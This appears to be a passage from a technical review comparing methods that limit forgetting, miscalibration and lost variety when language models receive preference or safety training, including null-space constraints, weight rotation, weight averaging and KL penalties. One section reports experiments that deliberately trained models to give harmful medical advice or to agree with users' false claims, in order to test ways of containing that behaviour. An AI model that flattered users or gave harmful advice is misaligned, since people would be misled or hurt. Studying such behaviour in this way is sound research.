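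The two studies may conflict because they differ greatly in what they protect, though neither tests this explanation. Chavan and colleagues closed off nearly all the directions of each matrix, so confining the final step exactly was a strong restriction. Ma and colleagues protected a single gradient in this comparison, so many harmful steps still satisfy the constraint. OGPSA also protects only a few gradients, and where to apply its projection remains an open practical question.

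The OGPSA and Subspace Tuning studies also differ on refreshing the protected directions. In Subspace Tuning, recomputing them every 10 steps helped the model learn but lowered its scores on earlier abilities by 3 to 5 points. Each refresh bases the protected directions on the current weights, including any damage already done. OGPSA instead measures the loss on the same kinds of data at every refresh.

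### Keeping a layer's outputs unchanged

A null-space constraint protects a layer's outputs rather than a loss. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the layer's inputs on protected data, any update with $\Delta W K=0$, however large, leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method of this type, Adam-NSCL, which projects updates into an approximate null space of the old tasks' inputs.

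*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning for safety. The method, NSPO, runs the original model on 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code, and records each layer's inputs in a matrix $K$, with one column per token. Because $K$ is very wide, NSPO works with the smaller square matrix $KK^\top$. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in the layer's input space, and its eigenvalue is the total squared size of the recorded inputs along that direction. NSPO collects the directions with near-zero eigenvalues in a matrix $\hat U$ and multiplies every gradient by $\hat U\hat U^\top$, which removes the gradient's components along all other directions.

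For example, a layer might take three numbers as input and receive $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ from the protected data. The only unused direction is $(0,0,1)$, so if one row of the gradient is $(3,4,5)$, the projected row is $(0,0,5)$. The layer's output stays the same for any input whose third number is zero, including inputs that were not in the protected data, such as $(1,2,0)$. The output can change for an input of $(1,0,1)$.

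In a real model, thousands of tokens use almost every direction a little, so requiring eigenvalues of exactly zero could leave nothing to train. NSPO therefore keeps directions with eigenvalues up to 0.0005, which makes the guarantee approximate. For an update confined to these directions,

$$\|\Delta W K\|^2\le 0.0005\,\|\Delta W\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The outputs on all protected inputs together can thus change by at most 2.2% of the size of the update.

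An exact constraint on every trained layer would preserve the model's final answer, because if the first layer's outputs don't change, neither do the second layer's inputs, and so on through the model. A cutoff makes the constraint approximate, so small errors can build up from layer to layer. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, so using Adam could weaken the guarantee as well.

### NSPO's results

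Niu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with rewards from a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Harmful responses became rarer on all seven safety tests. The table shows two of the safety tests, where lower scores are better, and five of the seven general tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
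|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 13.83% | 0.50% | 7.50% | 0.18% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful responses | 41.88% | 19.54% | 34.15% | 16.81% |
| MMLU | 71.71% | 71.74% | 63.79% | 63.64% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 27.72% | 27.68% | 23.18% | 22.47% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 94.35% | 94.33% | 96.15% | 93.23% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 81.65% | 81.96% | 75.44% | 76.42% |
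| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.07% | 24.05% | 13.37% | 13.43% |

Qwen's general scores barely changed. Llama lost about three points on AlpacaEval and little elsewhere. By comparison, DPO on safety labels lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 75.44% to 62.55% and its MMLU score to 57.78%. That DPO run used a $\beta$ of 0.001, far below the common value of 0.1, so it may overstate the damage DPO usually does.

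Some of the tests are closely related to the protected data. Its mathematics examples came from GSM8K, and its general instructions came from the project behind AlpacaEval. MMLU is better evidence that the protection extends beyond that data, but it is a multiple-choice test. None of the seven tests requires short factual answers from memory, as SimpleQA does.

NSPO drops the KL penalty because the penalty pulls the model back towards a less safe reference model. In a comparison on the same tasks, GRPO without the penalty made the models safer but damaged their general abilities. GRPO with the penalty preserved those abilities but improved safety much less, while NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities. The comparison used only one penalty strength, which the paper gives as 0.1 in its main text and 0.001 in its table of settings, and a difference that large could change the outcome.

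A lower eigenvalue cutoff leaves fewer directions free, which preserved general scores better but reduced safety. A higher cutoff had the opposite effect. Increasing the protected data from 500 to 2,000 examples acted like a lower cutoff, because more inputs use more directions. Mixing the three kinds of protected data preserved general abilities better than any one alone.

Plots of the weights suggest that NSPO moved them further than either version of GRPO, yet it disturbed internal activations on general prompts less than GRPO without a penalty did. This fits the earlier finding that the size of an update is a poor predictor of damage. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) proposes a similar constraint for the opposite situation, fine-tuning a model after reinforcement learning has taught it to reason.

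### Rotating the weights

RoPO constrains the update without using any protected data. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that some of a model's knowledge lies in the angles between its neurons, where a neuron is the list of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs. The paper's measurements suggest that DPO pushes neurons towards similar directions, more strongly when $\beta$ is small.

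RoPO therefore trains a single rotation $R$ for all the neurons in a matrix, along with a separate length $m_i$ for each one:

$$w_i'=m_i\,R\,\frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}.$$

A rotation turns all the neurons' weight vectors together, so the angles between them stay the same. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this requires training about 16,000 parameters, an eighth as many as rank-16 LoRA. Yang and colleagues apply the rotation only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers and keep the ordinary DPO loss.

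A layer's outputs can change even when the angles between its neurons stay fixed. For example, if a layer has neurons $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the input $(1,0)$ produces outputs 1 and 0. A quarter turn moves the neurons to $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, which are still at right angles, but the same input now produces 0 and −1. RoPO's guarantee about the geometry of the weights therefore doesn't extend to how the model responds to any particular question.

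To test retention, Yang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions. They then trained it to follow general instructions, using supervised tuning followed by preference training. The table shows average accuracy on the eight sets, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 as a measure of how well the model learned to follow instructions.

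| Method | Common sense | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 85.0% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 83.8% | 11.6% |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0% | 9.4% |
| IPO (a DPO variant that limits the preference gap) | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| SimPO | 70.5% | 12.7% |
| RoPO | 85.4% | 13.7% |

RoPO kept only slightly more common-sense accuracy than LoRA or IPO, but it learned much more from the preference data. Together, these results are better evidence that it preserves knowledge than a high retention score alone. Even DPO lost just 1.2 points of common-sense accuracy.

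The much larger losses for some other methods are partly due to how the models worded their answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, SimPO scored 33.6%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Yang and colleagues saw models write out an option's content without choosing it, or reply that they didn't know. RoPO's benefit was smaller in a second experiment, where preference training on mathematics lowered accuracy on science questions from 58.9% to 57.2% with DPO and to 58.7% with RoPO.

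It is unclear how much of this comes from the rotation, because RoPO changes only attention weights, and Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers protected old facts well. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that trained the lengths and directions of the same matrices without fixing the angles. It learned less from preferences, but they report no common-sense scores for it.

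### Constraining signals instead of weights

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal to the model's internal activations each time it generates a token, without changing the weights. A small network trained on human preferences estimates how good the response is likely to be, and DNAlign adjusts the signal to raise that estimate. It then removes the part of the signal that lies along the main directions of the model's activations on harmless prompts.

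This looks like a null-space constraint but guarantees much less. In NSPO, the update multiplies the input, so $\Delta W h=0$ leaves the output for $h$ unchanged. In DNAlign, the signal $u$ adds to the activation, and the next layer computes

$$W(h+u)=Wh+Wu.$$

The term $Wu$ is generally nonzero, even when $u$ is orthogonal to $h$. The projection keeps the activation's component along the protected directions fixed, but the output for a harmless prompt can still change.

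With DNAlign, the average reward of Vicuna 7B on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts rose from 0.14 to 1.23. Dang and colleagues measured preservation mainly by how many words the responses shared with responses people preferred and by how rarely they repeated phrases. Neither measure tests whether the answers are true. The facts in the weights are intact, since removing the signal restores the original model, but users see only the responses generated with the signal in place. Generating responses one at a time also took more than twice as long.

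### What each method guarantees

| Method | What stays fixed | How exactly | For which data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Loss on the protected examples | To first order, while the gradients are fresh | 400 helpful and factual examples |
| Subspace Tuning | Effect of the strongest directions in each weight matrix | Exactly, without a refresh | No specific data |
| NSPO | Outputs of each trained layer | Approximately, because of the cutoff | Inputs from 1,000 examples, and mixtures of them |
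| RoPO | Angles between neurons | Exactly | None; any output can change |
| DNAlign | The weights, and activations along protected directions | Exactly | Directions come from harmless prompts, but any output can change |

Only OGPSA and NSPO guarantee anything about the model's loss or its layers' outputs on chosen data, so developers could choose data that targets factual recall. For example, they could give NSPO the inputs from trivia questions on some subjects and then test recall on others, counting attempts separately from correct answers. The training should use ordinary preference pairs, because teaching models to refuse harmful requests, the main use of both methods so far, makes it especially hard to tell whether a model has lost a fact or is withholding it.

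## Do KL penalties, replay and weight averaging work as well?

Gradient projection and null-space constraints close off some directions in weight space. Four other remedies leave every direction open and limit something else.

| Remedy | What it limits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Changes in output probabilities on chosen prompts | The reference model's probabilities during training |
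| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Movement of weights that matter for earlier data | An importance estimate for each weight |
| Replay | How far the training data departs from earlier data | Earlier or general examples |
| Weight averaging | The size of the final update | The weights from before and after training |

If a model has weights $\theta_0$ before preference training and $\theta$ afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

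$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Weight averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ halves every entry of the update without changing its direction or rank. It therefore limits how far the model moves but doesn't restrict the update to particular directions, as a subspace constraint does. Developers can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

### Reward against forgetting in OpenLLaMA

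*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the main early comparison of these remedies. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on user-shared conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless, mainly by rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

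As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its accuracy on common-sense and exam questions rose and then fell.

Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, penalties on the distance from the starting weights, LoRA, distillation (here a penalty on changes in output probabilities), and two kinds of averaging. They ran most methods at several settings and plotted reward against old abilities, so the methods can be compared at the same reward. All the methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, simply averaging the weights from before and after training preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods.

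Lin and colleagues also tested replay by mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as the preference data. Replay beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. The largest replay set had about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the pretraining data, so it may have left out text that some abilities depend on.

One experiment with PPO compared weight averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging had a much better trade-off. Training collapsed with penalties smaller than these, so the comparison covers a narrow range.

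The experiments did not include EWC, gradient projection or a null-space constraint, so they don't show that averaging beats the methods in the previous section. They are also weak evidence about factual recall, because reading comprehension and translation questions supply most of the information the model needs.

### Why averaging helped, and why layers differ

Lin and colleagues explain the result by analysing simple classifiers that rely on sets of features, such as a dog's shape or the texture of its fur. Each feature sometimes fails. Averaging two classifiers that use different features produces one that can use both sets, so its features are less likely to all fail at once. Averaging helps more when the two classifiers have similar tasks, because both sets of features are then relevant to the same answer.

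Preference training and older abilities probably overlap most in a model's early layers, which do general work such as representing words, so the theory predicts that averaging these layers will help most. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old-task scores, and they saw the same pattern after DPO and PPO. This supports the prediction about layers, but it doesn't show that a wider range of features caused the improvement.

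Part of the benefit of averaging may come simply from shortening the update. If the preference gain levels off and small changes do little harm, a fraction $\alpha$ of the update might give $2\alpha-\alpha^2$ of the full gain and $\alpha^2$ of the full damage. Half the update would then give 75% of the gain and 25% of the damage. But early stopping and distance penalties also shorten the update, so this can't explain why averaging beat them.

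Lin and colleagues built on the layer result with heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each of the three groups of layers its own averaging ratio. The method keeps the mean ratio fixed and searches for the combination that makes about 2,000 high-reward responses most likely. At the same reward, using separate ratios preserved more than using a single ratio after all three kinds of preference training. Six or nine groups did slightly worse than three, probably because more ratios allow more overfitting to the reward.

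They also applied the method to two released DPO models. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on older tasks.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr 7B, layer-wise average | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma, layer-wise average | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

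The improvements are small but consistent. The win rates don't include a model averaged with a single ratio, so we can't tell from them how much the separate ratios contributed. The mean ratio was 0.2, which by the paper's formula keeps only a fifth of the update. An improvement from so little of the update would be surprising, so the formula may have the two models reversed.

### Averaging also recovers calibration

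Later work has not always found such a good trade-off. Weight averaging also reduced the gains in the legal domain in the CapTrack experiments, and it removed much of the safety gain in the OGPSA comparison.

The results for calibration are more encouraging. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) averaged the weights of base models with those of the finished assistants made from them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the assistants. Averaging reduced the calibration error substantially, and for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best averaged model was over four percentage points more accurate than the assistant.

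The table shows two of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages follow an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

| Test | Assistant's share | Accuracy: base, assistant, average | ECE: assistant, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 90% | 46.5%, 50.7%, 51.0% | 0.198, 0.074 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 70% | 31.5%, 29.1%, 33.0% | 0.320, 0.065 |

On BBH, moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model removed more than half of the calibration error. Hu and colleagues highlight the best ratio for each test. This selection could explain small gains in accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain such large falls in calibration error. Some averaged versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also gave more varied answers than the assistant while remaining useful.

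These averages partly undo all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the lost calibration came from preference training. Models closer to the base model also followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text.

### Does drift in the outputs predict forgetting?

Weight averaging and weight penalties limit changes in the weights, whereas a KL penalty limits changes in what the model is likely to write. The KL penalty has some support from Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting depends closely on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

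The first experiment used a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and tested whether it could still recognise clothing. Drift in the network's outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised training.

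The network could reach perfect accuracy in several ways. Suppose that for an even digit it starts by giving 40% probability to "8", 20% to "4" and 40% to odd digits. The closest distribution that is always right keeps "8" and "4" in the same ratio, at 67% and 33%, and its KL divergence from the starting distribution is $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$. Always answering "4" is equally accurate but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2)=1.61$.

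Supervised labels can push the network towards an arbitrary choice such as "4". Reinforcement learning reweights answers the network already gives, so the network tends to stay closer to its starting point. When Shenfeld and colleagues drew supervised labels from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed the target distribution and forgetting changed as predicted.

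In their experiments with Qwen2.5 3B, drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker relationship in Llama and Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The table shows some of its results. Forgetting is the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Training | KL divergence | Drop on other tasks |
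|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
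| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Supervised, larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced little drift and little forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. But among the supervised runs, more drift did not always mean more forgetting. The 0.52 figure pools tasks with very different amounts of drift, including an arithmetic game where the divergence reached 1,255, and each estimate used only 100 prompts. The relationship within a single task could therefore be stronger than the pooled figure suggests.

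Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.05 and without one. The penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute GRPO's low forgetting to training on the model's own current responses. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when they generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, but not when all the responses came from the original model.

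*Retaining by Doing* offers an idealised explanation in which a model has one component for old knowledge and another for the new task, and reinforcement learning can move the new component while leaving the old one in place. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the best solution in a similar setting gives the old component its correct share of the probability. However, the target distribution in this proof already includes the old behaviour, whereas a preference dataset doesn't specify what the model should do on unrelated questions.

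### Drift on which prompts?

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the usual KL penalty can miss drift on earlier tasks because it is computed only on the training prompts. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning without preventing that forgetting.

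They prove that drift on the *old* task limits how much performance on it can fall:

$$|\eta_{\mathrm{before}}-\eta_{\mathrm{after}}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on the old task, $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens. $\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on old prompts and the old model's responses to them.

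If answers score 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, a KL divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points for responses of up to 100 tokens. The limit rises to 32 points at 1,000 tokens, so the guarantee is loose for long answers. Drift measured on new prompts gives a similar guarantee for old prompts only if the two sets are sufficiently alike.

This result leads to EWC. The divergence is zero before training and can't be negative, so its slope at the starting weights $\tilde\theta$ is zero and a small update affects it only through its curvature. If we also ignore interactions between weights,

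$$\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}\approx\frac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2.$$

$F_k$ is the average squared sensitivity of the old model's log-probabilities to weight $k$. The right side is the EWC penalty that LaLoRA uses, although the original method estimates $F_k$ from labelled examples. EWC therefore approximately limits output drift.

EWC's approximation can fail when weights interact. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but EWC penalises this as much as raising both by 0.1. Gradient projection would block only the second change, which alters the output. In the digit experiment, EWC's measure of weight change explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

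Luo and colleagues propose a less demanding variant that needs no old data. It treats the weights that moved most during the previous task as important and penalises further movement in them. This reduced forgetting at three model sizes. However, the method protects no weights during the first task, so it wouldn't help a developer running one round of preference training unless they had a record of earlier weight changes. The argument for judging a weight's importance by its movement also assumes plain gradient steps, not Adam's.

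A KL penalty can also do too little in supervised training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from news stories and biomedical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse at instruction following, mathematics and coding by about as much with a KL penalty as without one. They had more success using KL divergence as the main objective, training a copy of the model to match the original's predictions for each sentence when the original was given the preceding text.

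### Responses outside the preference pairs

DPO's link to the KL penalty may not protect a model from drift. The objective behind DPO covers every response the model could give, but the loss on a finite dataset uses only the preferred and rejected responses. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAPO* that the loss can therefore miss the knowledge in other responses.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 20% of the time, the rejected one 20%, and a third response 60%. Here are two possible results of training:

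| Response | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Rejected | 20% | 3% | 9% |
| The model's usual answer | 60% | 67% | 1% |

In both results, the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is identical. But in result B the model has almost stopped giving its usual answer. Lee and colleagues observed a milder version, in which DPO made models less likely to repeat the answers they had given before training.

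Their remedy, base-anchored preference optimization (BAPO), generates one such answer $y_b$ for each prompt and adds a penalty when it becomes less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BAPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big).$$

With $\lambda=5$, the value in the main experiments, result A adds no penalty and result B adds about 20.

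Lee and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on six style preferences, such as concise or friendly answers, using a separate rank-32 adapter for each. The table shows average scores, with standard deviations across the preferences in brackets.

| Test | Before | DPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social common sense | 72.0 | 69.7 (0.1) | 71.6 (0.8) |
| School science | 79.8 | 78.5 (2.1) | 81.0 (0.6) |
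| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 (2.5) | 55.1 (0.6) |
| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 (8.4) | 66.1 (3.0) |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 (4.8) | 80.6 (1.2) |
| New pairs ranked correctly | – | 93.2 (3.1) | 97.8 (2.3) |

BAPO preserved knowledge slightly better than DPO on average and much more consistently across preferences. It also ranked new preference pairs more accurately, so it did not preserve knowledge merely by learning less. The benefit was much smaller in Gemma 2B, where average knowledge-test scores differed by at most 0.3 points and both methods ranked 95.4% of the style pairs correctly.

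Lee and colleagues also varied the adapter's rank and found that higher ranks increased forgetting under DPO, while BAPO preserved knowledge even at high ranks. This is some evidence that a low rank can protect a model during preference training, although BAPO's extra loss term reduced the need for it.

BAPO still uses only the training prompts. The results suggest that anchoring these answers can help on other questions, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this. The penalty also protects only one answer per prompt, so the model could become less varied without increasing the penalty.

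### Should a constraint target outputs or directions?

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared output penalties directly with constraints on weight directions. They tested the reverse of the usual problem, training a model on a new task while trying to preserve its alignment. They compared seven methods:

- mixing in examples of aligned behaviour, sometimes with extra weight
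- a KL penalty on those examples
- a penalty on changes in internal activations
- gradient projection
- Safe LoRA, which projects adapter updates onto directions linked to earlier alignment training
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- O-LoRA, which assigns different tasks to perpendicular low-rank subspaces.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading to other topics. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to represent the behaviour they wanted to preserve. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight preserved alignment but made the model worse at the new task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between preserving alignment and learning the task.

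In the other experiment, Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model became better at mathematics but more likely to agree with false claims. Gradient projection had the best result, and penalties on outputs or internal activations also looked promising. The results varied widely over six runs, so this is weak evidence for gradient projection. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA also constrain the update subspace but did poorly, which suggests that the choice of subspace matters more than having a constraint.

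The KL penalty and mixing used the same aligned examples. Mixing trains the model towards the written answers from the first step, even if its own answers were already good, whereas a KL penalty has no effect until the model's probabilities start to drift. This difference may explain why mixing led to overfitting, although Azarbal and colleagues did not test this.

An output constraint should also leave more room for learning than an exact null-space constraint, because it forbids fewer updates for the same protected data. Applying the null-space constraint to every trained layer keeps the KL divergence on that data at zero, but the divergence can also be zero without the constraint if changes in different layers cancel out. However, the null-space constraint also preserves each layer's outputs for linear combinations of its protected inputs, while a KL penalty gives no guarantee beyond the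 examples it uses.

In the experiments on learning new facts, a KL penalty protected old facts better than LoRA or EWC did, which also favours targeting output drift. But a KL penalty on preference prompts alone is a poor substitute for one on data that represents the abilities to protect. Azarbal and colleagues also found that the choice of data was decisive. Corrections of errors about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with false claims about them, but corrections of false claims about capital cities did not.

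## Can a subspace constraint keep confidence and variety intact?

Very few experiments have measured expected calibration error (ECE) or diversity after preference training with a subspace constraint. The main results for OGPSA, a gradient-projection method, and NSPO, a null-space method, cover safety, accuracy and instruction following, but not calibration or diversity. A study of RoPO, which rotates the weights, reports a gain in diversity. The closest experiments on calibration use constrained adapters in supervised classification, where the loss already discourages overconfidence.

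Much of the answer must therefore come from reasoning about what each constraint permits. The arguments below about gradient projection and null-space constraints are inferences of this kind, and experiments have not yet confirmed them.

### A small update that ruins calibration

Suppose a model assigns raw scores, called logits, of 2, 1, 0 and 0 to options A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question, which gives A a probability of 0.61. Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated on questions like this one, so each option is correct as often as its probability implies. Training then multiplies all four logits by 2.5.

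| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 61% | 61% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Chance that two sampled answers match | 44% | 84% |

The model still prefers A and is right just as often, so an accuracy test would not detect that it has become badly overconfident and lost much of its variety. Two samples now agree 84% of the time.

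A very small update can do this. The last layer's output matrix has one row of weights per token. The score for A is $w_A\cdot h$, where $w_A$ is A's row and $h$ is the layer's input, so multiplying the rows for A, B, C and D by 2.5 multiplies their scores by 2.5. The update is zero outside these four rows, so its rank is at most four, and a rank-16 adapter on this matrix could learn it easily. If the model has 128,000 tokens and all the rows have the same length, the update is less than 1% of the size of the matrix.

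Developers often leave the output matrix out of LoRA training. Adapters in earlier layers would then have to sharpen the scores, and they might do it less exactly. But the rank-128 repair by Xiao and colleagues shows that low-rank updates can change calibration a great deal.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO encourages sharper probabilities because the model has to become overconfident in preferred responses to predict preferences accurately. A rank limit does not remove this incentive.

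*BA-DPO* found that standard DPO amplified a bias about as much with LoRA, which limits the rank of the update, as with full fine-tuning. A loss that adjusts for the bias removed 79% and 90% of the amplification on two measures with full fine-tuning, and 84% and 93% with LoRA. These measures show how strongly a model exaggerates a preference, but they are not calibration scores.

### Gradient projection lets the first step through

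OGPSA keeps the loss on protected examples constant to first order. To see whether this would prevent sharpening, let $s$ be the number that multiplies the scores, with $s=1$ before training. The slope of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k z_k-z_{\mathrm{correct}}\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is the original score of option $k$ and $p_k$ is its current probability. The sum is the average score of an answer sampled from the model, and $z_{\mathrm{correct}}$ is the score of the correct answer. If each option is correct as often as its probability implies, these two quantities have the same average. In the example both are 1.45, so the slope is zero.

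This agrees with the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues that a simple re-weighting of answers can't lower the loss of a calibrated model. It also exposes a gap in gradient projection. Let $v$ be the direction in weight space that sharpens the scores, $g$ the preference gradient, and $u$ the gradient of the protected loss, rescaled to length one. Because the slope along $v$ is zero, $u\cdot v=0$. The projected gradient $\tilde g=g-(g\cdot u)u$ therefore satisfies

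$$\tilde g\cdot v=g\cdot v-(g\cdot u)(u\cdot v)=g\cdot v.$$

Projection leaves the sharpening part of the preference gradient unchanged. On the first step, it does not protect a perfectly calibrated model, which has the most calibration to lose.

The gap comes from averaging over questions. On a single question, the slope of the loss depends on which option is correct.

| Correct option | Share of questions | Slope of the loss |
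|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | −0.55 |
| B | 22% | +0.45 |
| C or D | 17% | +1.45 |

Sharpening lowers the loss on questions the model gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong, and in a calibrated model the two effects cancel. OGPSA would block sharpening from the start if it protected each question's loss separately. But protecting 400 examples this way would take up to 400 forbidden directions instead of two, which would leave less room for preference learning.

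Protecting the model's average confidence instead of its loss might require fewer forbidden directions. In the example, confidence rises at a rate of 0.34 as $s$ increases from 1, so a constraint on confidence would block the first step with only one forbidden direction. However, the constraint would also hold average confidence fixed when training made the model more or less accurate, and it would allow overconfidence on some questions to offset underconfidence on others.

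### What refreshing the gradient adds

Refreshing the protected gradients, as Sun and colleagues do, can help once the model is slightly overconfident. The slope is then no longer zero (it is 0.056 at $s=1.1$), so a fresh gradient will include some of the sharpening direction.

In the simplest case, training can change only $s$. If each step raises $s$ by 0.01 and the gradient is refreshed after five steps, $s$ stops at 1.05, with a confidence of 0.63. Without a refresh, 78 steps would raise $s$ to 1.78 and confidence to 0.82. Refreshing would therefore prevent most of the damage, but it would not undo the first five steps, because projection also blocks movement back towards $s=1$.

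A real model can change in many other ways, which makes refreshing less reliable. Suppose the protected loss rises by 0.03 for each unit of sharpening and by 0.3 for each unit of another change, such as in how the model words its answers. Before projection, a preference step would sharpen the scores by one unit and change nothing else. After projection, it still sharpens them by 0.99 units but also moves the wording by 0.10 units in the direction that lowers the loss, so the two effects on the protected loss cancel.

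The constraint thus allows the model's calibration to worsen as long as the model improves on the protected examples in another way. Frequent refreshes improved the SimpleQA score in the OGPSA experiments, but that score measures correct answers, so we can't use it to tell which of these two cases is closer to reality.

### A null-space constraint can hold probabilities fixed

An exact null-space constraint would block the sharpening update. Multiplying the four rows by 2.5 changes the protected question's scores by 3, 1.5, 0 and 0, but the constraint allows no change. If every layer's outputs on the protected inputs stay the same, so do the final probabilities. Confidence, accuracy and ECE on those questions therefore can't change, however far the weights move in the permitted directions.

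This guarantee holds only if the model's other parameters stay frozen. For example, many models multiply each number in $h$ by a trainable factor just before the output matrix. Multiplying all these factors by 2.5 would multiply every score by 2.5. A method that only projects updates to weight matrices would not prevent this.

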